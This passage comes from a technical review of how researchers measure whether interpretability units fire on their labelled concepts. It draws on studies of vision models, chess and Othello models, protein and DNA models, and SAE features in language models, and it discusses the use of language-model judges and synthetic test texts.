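These percentages appear to count any activation above zero. The paper's captions give the threshold as 80% of the neuron's maximum, but a follow-up paper lists the same percentages under a threshold of zero, which also fits the median activations.

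Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and only 20 of the other 50 had their names confirmed. Yet in the naming step, every name had scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for separating the two groups of photographs. "Fire hydrant" scored 0.99, but 94% of fire hydrant images did not activate its neuron. The score counts correct answers across both groups, and the strongly activating group was smaller. A name that fits hardly any photograph can therefore score well, because not fitting is the correct answer for the larger group.

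Some neurons passed the test even though their firing is only weak evidence that their concept is present. Neuron 43 fires on 96% of images of central reservations, the strips that divide the two sides of a road, and on 85% of other images. If one image in 50 showed a central reservation, knowing that the neuron fired would raise the probability that an image shows one from 2% to about 2.2%. A Mann–Whitney test still found a highly significant difference for this neuron, because images of central reservations activate it more strongly than other images do.

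Search results are also imperfect labels. Most of the crosswalk images that Dalal and colleagues show as misses for neuron 1 were computer-generated, unlike the photographs the network was trained on. One showed mostly sky and a sign, with no crosswalk visible on the ground, so it shouldn't count as a miss.

The follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), looked at ways to reduce firings on non-target images. One is to raise the threshold. Neuron 43 fires on 85% of non-target images at a threshold of zero, 58% at a fifth of its maximum activation, 20% at two-fifths and 3% at three-fifths. The paper's main table gives the share of target images only at zero, so it doesn't show how much sensitivity falls at higher thresholds. Another way is to require several neurons to fire together, though this misses more target images. Neuron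 22 fires on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 fire together on 95% of skyscraper images and 29% of others, and adding neuron 26 lowers these figures to 81% and 13%.

Dalal and colleagues call the share of non-target images that activate a neuron its *error margin*. They suggest that the share of the neuron's firings that are wrong will be no higher than this. That confuses P(active | no concept) with P(no concept | active). Their example is a neuron for "buffet", whose activation exceeds a fifth of its maximum on 12.4% of non-target images. If 100 out of 10,000 images showed a buffet, the neuron would pass that threshold on at most 84 of them, because it activates above zero on only 84% of buffet images. It would also pass the threshold on about 1,225 of the other 9,900 images, so at least 94% of its firings would be wrong.

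The error margin also depends on which non-target images the researcher uses. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from the original annotated dataset, after paying online workers to fill in missing labels. The buffet neuron's margin rose from 12.4% to 25.8%, while neuron 43's margin at a threshold of zero fell from 85% to 45%.

### Board games, where a program knows the position

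With photographs, a researcher often can't tell whether an apparent miss is an error by the unit or an error in the label. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The models are given only a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but a program can replay the moves to determine exactly where every piece is. For chess, the paper defines 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares. Tasks about the first letter of a word also have known answers, because the spelling determines them.

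They trained SAEs on each model and scored the features with F1, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

Their *coverage* score is the average, across properties, of the highest F1 that any single feature reaches, using whichever firing threshold works best. For their *reconstruction* score, which uses many features together, they found every feature with a precision of at least 95% for a property in 1,000 games, then predicted the property in another 1,000 games whenever any of those features fired. They compared the features with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations fitted to the labels.

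| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE features, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The probes show that the activations contain almost complete information about the board, so missing information can't explain the low coverage. Coverage alone can't distinguish features that miss instances from features that fire when they shouldn't. An F1 of 0.48 could mean perfect precision with a sensitivity of 32%, or perfect sensitivity with a precision of 32%. The reconstruction score suggests that the features miss instances, because features that are each at least 95% precise together recover most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features respond to a combination, such as a white pawn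 on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a feature is precise for the pawn but doesn't fire when the pawn is there without the knight.

Even with exact labels, researchers have to choose when to measure activations and which labels to count. A chess position is undefined halfway through a move, so Karvonen and colleagues measured activations only just before White moves. They also left out pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess from how early it is in the game. An SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

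Some of the results for chess strategy have a similar weakness. The best feature for "the player to move can give check" had an F1 of 0.54, but a feature from a model with random weights reached 0.52. A unit that fires on every position has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. If 35% of positions allowed a check, such a unit would have an F1 of 0.52. The best features for forks and pins scored 0.38 and 0.33. Linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67 on these, so the model may not represent forks and pins in a form that any single feature could pick up.

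### Proteins and partly covered regions

The database Swiss-Prot collects decades of biologists' protein annotations. Its expert curators record properties such as binding sites and domains, which are long regions with their own structure or function. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are single amino acids, and compared the SAE features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

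The units and the labels often differ in size. One feature fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It fires on nothing else in the test set, but its sensitivity per amino acid is only 1.1%. It also fires in every one of these domains, so calling it insensitive would be misleading. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

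$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings inside the domains}}{\text{all firings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one firing}}{\text{all domains}}$$

The recombinase feature's recall rises from 0.011 to 1.0, and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.0.

Recall per domain measures whether a unit fires anywhere in a domain, not how much of the domain it marks. Long domains also make high recall easy to achieve. A unit that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would fire on at least one amino acid in 95% of domains of length 300. Such a unit would have low precision, since few of its firings would fall inside the right kind of domain. But F1 now combines recall counted over domains with precision counted over firings, so the identity that links sensitivity to precision, firing rate and base rate no longer applies.

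With this scoring, up to 2,548 features in a layer had an F1 above 0.5 for at least one concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Simon and Zou chose feature-concept pairs on one half of their proteins and required them to pass again on the other half, which guards against chance matches. In SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, no features matched the biological concepts, though hundreds still tracked individual amino acids.

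Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 million. They found features with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 of 476 concepts, including about 76% of domains but only about 15% of motifs. The scoring may account for part of this gap, because a firing anywhere in a long domain counts as correct and is enough to count the whole domain as found, while a motif has only a few positions where a firing would count.

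### Gaps in expert annotations

Swiss-Prot's curators haven't annotated everything, so a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on a motif called the Nudix box. The feature also fired strongly on one protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, and another database confirmed that the protein has the motif.

In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much these gaps matter. They fitted linear probes to the activations of Boltz-1, the protein-structure model with the histidine feature, and scored them against two sets of labels. Swiss-Prot marks helices only where experiments have established them. The program DSSP uses a protein's three-dimensional structure to class every amino acid as helix, strand or coil. The helix probe had an F1 of 0.85 against DSSP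 and 0.41 against Swiss-Prot. Of its apparent false positives under the Swiss-Prot labels, 90% were in helices according to DSSP.

Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds. This is true of precision, which missing labels reduce. But sensitivity is measured only on the instances that annotators marked, so missing labels affect it only if those instances are unusual. For example, if curators mainly annotate well-studied protein families, and the model has also seen those families most often, measured sensitivity will be too high.

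Even with complete labels, single features matched their concepts imperfectly. Against DSSP labels, the best SAE feature for helices had an F1 of 0.73, and the best one for strands had 0.51. The probes at the same point in the model scored 0.85 and 0.82.

### Binding sites and viral DNA in genomes

Studies of DNA models also have to choose how much of the sequence each label covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used a database of sites where gene-regulating proteins attach to DNA. It converted each site on human chromosome 14 into labels for individual DNA letters, and counted a feature as active above 0.15. If recall is also counted by letter, a feature that fires on one letter in every site will look insensitive, as the recombinase feature did when recall was counted by amino acid.

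Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested a feature from Evo 2, a large DNA language model. Evo 2's developers had associated the feature with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The test set contained 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. To deal with partial firing, they smoothed the feature's activations along each genome. They then merged neighbouring clusters into regions and discarded weak or short ones. Scattered firings within a prophage could therefore count as a single detection.

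The resulting regions had an average Matthews correlation (the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables) of 0.636 with the verified prophages, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680. These scores are probably a little too low, because the annotations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two of the models in their study had flagged, and judged 22 of them to be likely viral DNA.

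The feature's behavior also varied widely between genomes, which the average does not show. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it gave a noisy signal throughout or fired only sparsely and outside the prophages.

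## Language models as judges of whether the concept is present

A language model can read a passage and rate how relevant neuroscience is to it, which is useful because no database marks every passage about neuroscience and no formula recognises one. In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic used such ratings to measure sensitivity, a method they call dataset filtering. A version of Claude rates a concept's relevance to each of many short passages from 0 to 10. The passages with high ratings become the test set, and the unit's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires.

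A fair test needs every kind of passage in which the concept comes up, in realistic proportions. When Claude filters passages from a corpus, the proportions come from the corpus, and Claude only has to recognise the concept. If Claude were asked to write passages about neuroscience instead, it might produce mostly textbook prose. Filtering works as long as Claude recognises all kinds of instance about equally well.

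The prompt gives Claude the passage and a description of the concept, but nothing about the unit. It asks Claude to consider how often the passage mentions or alludes to the concept and how central the concept is to the passage's meaning, then give a rating. Two months earlier, Templeton and colleagues had used a different prompt to measure precision. They showed Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 of a feature's firings, with the relevant text highlighted, and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how well the feature's label fitted.

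### Four features put to the test

Turner and colleagues tested four features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. The features were labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and those rated 9 or 10 went into the test set. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model the features came from, processed each passage as part of a 2,048-token text. A feature counted as firing if its activation was above zero on any token in the passage.

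The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test, with too few passages about it reaching the cut-off. The main evidence of the bridge feature's sensitivity is an earlier check by Templeton and colleagues, who ran the model on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The feature fired strongly on all of them and had the highest average activation of any feature. These are easy instances, though, since each sentence names the bridge and is about nothing else.

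The other three features did not fire on most of the passages in their test sets.

| Concept | A passage that the feature missed | Claude's rating | Feature that fired on the most passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Nerve fibres that don't grow through a scar | 10 | Experimental methods in studies of people |
| Transit infrastructure | Ring roads and tunnel-boring machines | 9 | No clear meaning |
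| Monuments and tourist destinations | The history and design of Angkor Wat | 9 | The history of tourist attractions |

The three features still ranked in roughly the top 0.1% to 10% of all features by how many of these passages they fired on. These ranks are less impressive than they sound, because the smallest dictionary had about a million features, so a feature at the 0.1% mark would have about a thousand above it. The ranking also favours features that fire on all sorts of text. For example, the top feature for brain sciences responds to experiments on people, whether or not the experiments concern the brain.

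Only one feature, labelled 1M/11480, combined a clear meaning with perfect sensitivity. It responds to the history of tourist attractions, and it fired on every passage about monuments and tourist destinations that Claude rated 9 or 10. Its score is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues used the same passages to pick it from a whole dictionary and to score it. A second set of passages would give a fairer estimate.

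The passage about nerve fibres shows how hard it can be to interpret a miss. It explains that axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, don't extend through a scar, and names several proteins that may hold back their growth. Claude gave it a 10 for "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", so under that description the feature clearly missed an instance. But Templeton and colleagues report that the feature fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, as well as on psychology and related philosophy. It may respond to neuroscience as a field of study, in which case it should not fire on a passage about proteins and scar tissue. A researcher could test this by having Claude rate the same corpus for the narrower concept.

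The passage about tunnels is harder to explain this way. Templeton and colleagues say that the transit feature fires strongly on tunnels, and its top examples include an underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco. But the feature did not fire on any token of a passage in which someone asks when to use a tunnel boring machine and when to drill and blast.

Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Turner and colleagues also found that other features often fired where the highlighted ones did not, so one feature's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE covers a concept.

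### How the wording of the concept changes the result

A unit can look insensitive because its concept is described too broadly, as the histidine feature did when its label was histidine in general. Anthropic's August 2024 update describes a similar case, in which a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the feature doesn't capture a clean concept, or "flower" is the wrong name for it.

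Tian and colleagues argue that low sensitivity to a described concept is more ambiguous for SAE features than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so if it fails to fire on its supposed concept, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is an approximation learned from the model's activations, and training may have produced a bad one, so the problem could be the description, the feature or both.

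The Angkor Wat passage shows how much a result can depend on one word of the description. Claude rated the passage 9 against the description "Monuments and popular tourist destinations". It wrote in its reasoning that the passage doesn't explicitly discuss tourism, and it based the rating largely on the temple's fame and architecture. Without "Monuments and", the rating might have fallen below the cut-off, and the passage would then not have counted as a miss.

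Researchers who test search engines have studied this problem more closely, because they also ask language models how relevant a passage is to a topic and can compare the answers with human ratings. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that agreement with human ratings depended heavily on how the prompt described the topic. Structured descriptions of what the searcher wanted could improve agreement over the original topics.

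The instructions around the description matter too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rephrasing the prompt reduced agreement from 0.89 to 0.24 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Rephrasing reduced agreement between people by only about 0.1. Some of the tasks involved checking answers to questions, so ratings of a passage's topic may be either more or less stable.

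A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only one can get almost any result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured this risk for studies that use language models to annotate text. In 94% of cases where no true difference existed, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Researchers should therefore settle the description and prompt before looking at the unit's activations, or use several prompts and report the whole range of results. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, tested judges in this second way with 90 prompts collected from 15 human experts and 15 language models.

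### The cut-off and the length of the passage

Because the prompt asks how central the concept is, a cut-off of 9 restricts the test to passages in which the concept is prominent. A travel diary that mentions a cathedral once might get a 3, and it would not count as a miss if a unit didn't fire on it. Feature 1M/11480 no longer has perfect sensitivity when the cut-off is lower, but some passages with lower ratings may contain little of the concept, so this doesn't necessarily make it a worse feature. Reporting sensitivity separately for each rating would show whether a unit misses central discussions or only passing mentions.

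The judge rates a whole passage, but an SAE feature has a separate activation on every token. Turner and colleagues counted a feature as firing on a passage if it fired on any of the 128 tokens. As with long protein domains, chance firings add up under this rule, so a unit that fired at random on 1% of tokens would fire at least once in 72% of passages. The three features' results are more striking because one firing anywhere in a passage was enough to count.

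The same mismatch can make a good unit score badly. Suppose a unit fires every time the word "tunnel" appears and on nothing else. If a tenth of the passages about transit infrastructure contain the word, the unit's sensitivity to transit infrastructure is 10%, although its sensitivity to its own concept is 100%. A rating of the whole passage can't distinguish this unit from one that detects transit infrastructure in general but misses most instances.

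One remedy is to ask the judge about individual tokens. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe two common tasks. In *detection*, a language model reads a description of a feature and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the feature fires on a particular highlighted token. To measure a unit's sensitivity to "tunnel", a researcher could have a judge mark every mention of a tunnel without seeing the activations, then count how many of the marked tokens the unit fires on.

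Another remedy is to build units that respond to whole topics. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides an SAE's dictionary in two and trains one part to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. The features in that part capture meaning and context, and the rest capture syntax. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives each feature a single activation for a whole 128-token passage, so the activation and the judge's rating refer to the same text.

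The judge and the model can also see different amounts of text. In the Anthropic test, Claude rated 128 tokens, but the features could respond to anything earlier in the 2,048-token text. A passage from the middle of an article about a bridge might mention only "its towers". The model could use the earlier text to resolve "its", but the judge, without that text, might give the passage a low rating, which would remove it from the test.

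### How accurate the judges are

Turner and colleagues compared ratings from several versions of Claude. The ratings correlated strongly and seldom differed by more than two points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give extreme ratings. The comparison used passages on which the relevant feature had fired, so it did not include misses, which come from passages on which the feature did not fire. However, they checked some of the highly rated misses by hand and agreed that the concept was present.

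Agreement between versions of Claude can't reveal errors they share. The model under test was also a version of Claude, so the judge may miss the concept in the same kinds of passage where the features fail to fire.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared cheaper judges with a stronger one, GPT-4o, using GPT-4o's ratings of about 288,000 sentences as the standard. The judges rate whether a sentence does not express, partly expresses or clearly expresses a feature's described concept.

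| Judge | Agreement where GPT-4o found no sign of the concept | Agreement where GPT-4o found it partly expressed | Agreement where GPT-4o found it clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |

Judges disagree most about partial cases, and Puri and colleagues discard sentences rated as partial. This removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove the instances that a unit is most likely to miss.

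The disagreements in the first column matter more than their percentages suggest, because most sentences don't contain the concept. GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on about 16,000 sentences in which GPT-4o found no sign of the concept, while the two models agreed that the concept was clearly expressed in only about 15,600. If GPT-4o mini had rated all 16,000 as clear instances, they would make up about half of a test set, but many of them probably got the middle rating and were excluded.

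Comparisons with human ratings of search results suggest that language models tend to overrate relevance. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) examined 4,412 pairs of queries and documents. The model's rating differed from the human one by at least two levels for 1,009 pairs, or 23%, and it was too high in 92% of those cases. Many of the errors appeared to involve documents close to the topic that left out important details. A judge with this bias would add near misses to a test set as instances of the concept, and a unit that correctly did not fire on them would look insensitive.

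Stronger models agree more closely with human judges. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) compared several models with assessors from the US standards institute NIST. On a four-point scale, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with one another, whichever prompt was used.

Accuracy also depends on which texts a researcher uses to check the judge. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model labelled texts for whether they contained a concept such as envy or democracy. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the examples checked, 500 for "investigation" and 600 for "democracy". For ambition and envy, four annotators labelled the examples, and the researchers kept only those with confident labels. A judge will usually do better on such a set than on ordinary text, which includes doubtful cases.

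High agreement on average scores can hide errors on individual texts. Paulo and Belrose asked people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the one text out of five on which a feature did not fire. Across 105 features, the human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.83. The model therefore tended to score higher on features that were easier for people to interpret, but the model and the people could still have chosen different texts in many trials.

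### Reducing the cost

Rating 160,000 passages for each of four concepts takes 640,000 ratings, each with written reasoning. Once the passages are rated for a concept, the same ratings can be used to test every feature in a dictionary, which is how Turner and colleagues ranked their features. Testing thousands of features with different labels would require a new set of ratings for each label.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce the cost of labelling text by using SAE features instead of a language model. One pass through the SAE labels a document for tens of thousands of concepts. When they looked for differences between datasets, methods that relied entirely on language models cost two to eight times as much. They still needed a language model judge to check the results. For example, when two features often fired on the same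 texts, a language model labelled a subset of the texts for both concepts, and Jiang and colleagues recalculated how often the concepts occurred together.

Rating fewer passages saves money, but the choice of passages can distort the result. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that uniform sampling wastes most of the raters' effort, because most inputs don't contain the concept. Puri and colleagues have a judge rate 500 sentences per feature, drawing about a third of them from the 5% with the highest activations. Their scores compare the activations of sentences with and without the concept, but simply counting misses in such a sample would overstate the unit's sensitivity. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of sentences and a unit fires on 5% of sentences, including half of the concept's instances. The sample would contain about 16 instances on which the unit fires and two on which it doesn't,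 so a sensitivity of 50% would look like 90%.

The remedy is to give each sentence a weight $w_i$ equal to one divided by its probability of selection:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the concept in sentence $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the unit fires on it. The few instances found among the many sentences with low activations then count for much more. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) used importance sampling, a related method, to choose images for human raters and reduced the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling. Combining several noisy ratings of each image with a Bayesian model reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold further. The study tested two vision models, so the savings may differ for text.

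Programs can also replace some of the ratings. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that rate passages using lists of terms and search patterns for each topic. A Claude Sonnet judge differed from the human rating by at least two grades on 5.3% of 7,402 passages from a search benchmark. The programs were that far off on 7.7%, or 5.6% when the researchers supplied some labelled passages. Such programs could search a far larger corpus for a rare concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But their lists of terms carry the same risk as a search for the word "brain", because a unit that responds to the same words will miss the same passages.

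## Writing new instances and rewriting old ones

Among 160,000 passages of ordinary text, Anthropic's researchers found too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the bridge feature. A language model can write twenty sentences about the bridge in a few seconds. Asking the model to include the concept replaces searching for it with a concept detector, but can go wrong in similar ways. The model may leave the concept out or write only a few obvious instances of it.

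The writer also needs something to work from, and what researchers supply largely determines which misses a test can find. Some supply a label for the unit. Others supply passages on which the unit fired and ask for more like them, or supply a single sentence and ask for a paraphrase.

### Sentences written from an explanation

Huang and colleagues took their 300 neuron explanations from the roughly 1,700 in OpenAI's collection that scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, then wrote a sentence around each one. The team counted the neuron as firing if its activation rose above zero on any token of the word or phrase. To find false alarms, they searched a large corpus for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation fitted each one.

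The team checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives whole tokens and has no direct access to their letters. For explanations that involved spelling, the team used a pattern-matching program to determine which sentences fitted. The team also removed ambiguous sentences.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the instances written for them, and the mean F1 was 0.56. When the team paired explanations with random neurons, F1 fell to zero, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for the others. OpenAI's own score did not predict which of the 300 explanations would do well. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although the scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range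 can weaken a correlation.

Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar explanations and fitted a linear probe to each group. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But a probe fitted to 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69, so most of that performance comes from having 16 neurons to fit, whatever their explanations. F1 also depends on the mix of sentences the researchers chose, because precision depends on it.

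A list of instances gives each one equal weight, however common it is. One neuron, which GPT-4 had explained as responding to "color-related words", fired in a sentence about a sky in shades of violet and pink but not in one about a garden in shades of magenta. In a list of 20 colours, magenta counts for a twentieth of the score, though it surely makes up less than a twentieth of all mentions of colour in ordinary text. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often the neuron misses colours in practice. But equal weighting makes the test good at finding errors. Five random texts would almost never expose the mistaken explanation "year 2000 and 2001", but this test exposes it at once because half of the written instances contain "2001".

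The writer needs a clear explanation to work from. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which makes it unclear whether question marks count. If the writer includes them and the neuron does not fire on them, the neuron appears to miss instances that the explanation may not cover. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is at least as vague.

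### One feature, three labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured how much such a test depends on the label. They took 300 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and collected several labels for each. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label alone. A sentence counted as a hit if the feature's activation exceeded half its highest recorded value.

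The default labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, and 21% of the sentences written from them were hits. The hit rate was 40% with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% with labels from a model that He and colleagues had trained for the task. The features and the counting rule were the same each time, so the labels account for the whole difference.

The training went through several stages, and the team shows how the label for one feature changed:

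| Label | Sentences that were hits |
|---|---|
| Naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| Shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 80% |
| Building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations and fates | 100% |

A researcher with only the first label would conclude that the feature is useless as a detector, and one with only the third would conclude that it is perfect. Each would be right about the concept they tested. The training rewards labels whose sentences activate the feature strongly, and He and colleagues note that this tends to narrow the labels. A rise in the hit rate can therefore mean that the label has become more accurate, or that it now covers a narrower concept.

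### Leaving the label out

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by never writing a label. They run a model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 excerpts on which a feature fires. Ten are its strongest firings, and the other five are a random sample that favours stronger firings. Each excerpt is the firing token plus the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini receives the 15 excerpts, with the firing tokens marked, and writes ten new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those texts on which it fires. With only ten texts per feature, each feature's score is rough.

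Under the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini must keep whatever the excerpts have in common and vary only what differs among them. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the excerpts mention the price of a Densuke watermelon and Oklahoma's choice of watermelon as its state vegetable. The new texts include a sorbet recipe and a text about a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party.

If the writer sees only the excerpts and no label, a wrong label can't be the reason a feature fails to fire on the new texts. A writer who saw excerpts about cancelled Royal Navy ships would write about cancelled Royal Navy ships, even if everyone else called the feature "naval ships". In a preliminary experiment, Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the excerpts, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They believe the labels were sometimes too general and misled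 the writer.

A feature might also fail to fire on a new text because the writer misunderstood the excerpts. To check, the team showed raters several excerpts for a feature and one more text, and asked how closely that text matched the excerpts. The extra text was a new text on which the feature had not fired, another real excerpt, or a text written for a different feature. The raters didn't know which.

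| Extra text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| Real excerpt | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for another feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failures were therefore about as convincing as the real excerpts. With only 24 real excerpts, the gap between 79% and 83% is a single rating. The study included only features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, because low sensitivity is most surprising for those features and people can judge them more easily. The results are weaker evidence about features whose excerpts have no obvious theme. A person may also overlook a detail that the feature depends on, such as the exact word before the firing token.

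The new texts could have been too easy if GPT-4.1-mini had copied the excerpts. Tian and colleagues looked for shared runs of tokens and found little sign of copying. A new text and an excerpt shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real excerpts. Pairs of new texts shared such runs slightly more often, at 4.3%, so ten new texts are a little less varied than ten real examples would be.

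About 30% of the new texts were too hard a test because five or fewer tokens came before the token that should have activated the feature, whereas the excerpts generally had ten. Failures were more common in these texts. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, and three of them may have scored zero because their texts began with the relevant words.

### Interpretable features that miss similar texts

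The team's most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less.

Interpretability and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the interpretability scores, since features with high sensitivity and low interpretability usually made sense when the team read their examples. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how often a feature fired (correlation −0.06).

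These figures describe a minority of the SAE's features. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired often enough to supply 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens and that still fired on at least 90% of their own excerpts after the surrounding text was removed. Without the second rule, a feature that fires only with a paragraph of context would fail on every short text, however well the text matched its concept. Of 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature SAE, 2,061 passed.

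The rules favour simple features, such as one that recognises the word "watermelon", over features that recognise a topic gradually over several sentences. They also remove features that fire unreliably on their own shortened examples, so the remaining features are probably more sensitive on average than those in the whole dictionary.

### Wider dictionaries and more active features

Tian and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths from Gemma Scope, a public collection, all trained on the same layer of the same model. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The average feature therefore missed about 14% of matching texts in the wider SAEs, up from about 7% in the narrower ones. Feature absorption is one possible cause.

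The rules for including features removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. If the removed features were less sensitive than the rest, the true decline is steeper than the measured one. The decline remained when the team made the 90% rule stricter or looser, and when they reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. It also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE (widths from 4,000 to 65,000), including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

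At a fixed width, SAEs that allow more features to be active at once had slightly higher sensitivity. In a later paper, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested OpenAI's explanations) found evidence of the opposite. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. They trained these on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, then measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. The table gives the averages for features the paper calls rare, which fired on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs.

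| Setting | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept per input: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Here width makes almost no difference, and keeping more features makes the rare ones less reliable. Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cut-off. When $k$ is large, many features score close to the lowest score kept, so a slight change of wording can push a feature out. One feature ranked last of the 128 that the SAE kept, then fell to 155th and stopped firing after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

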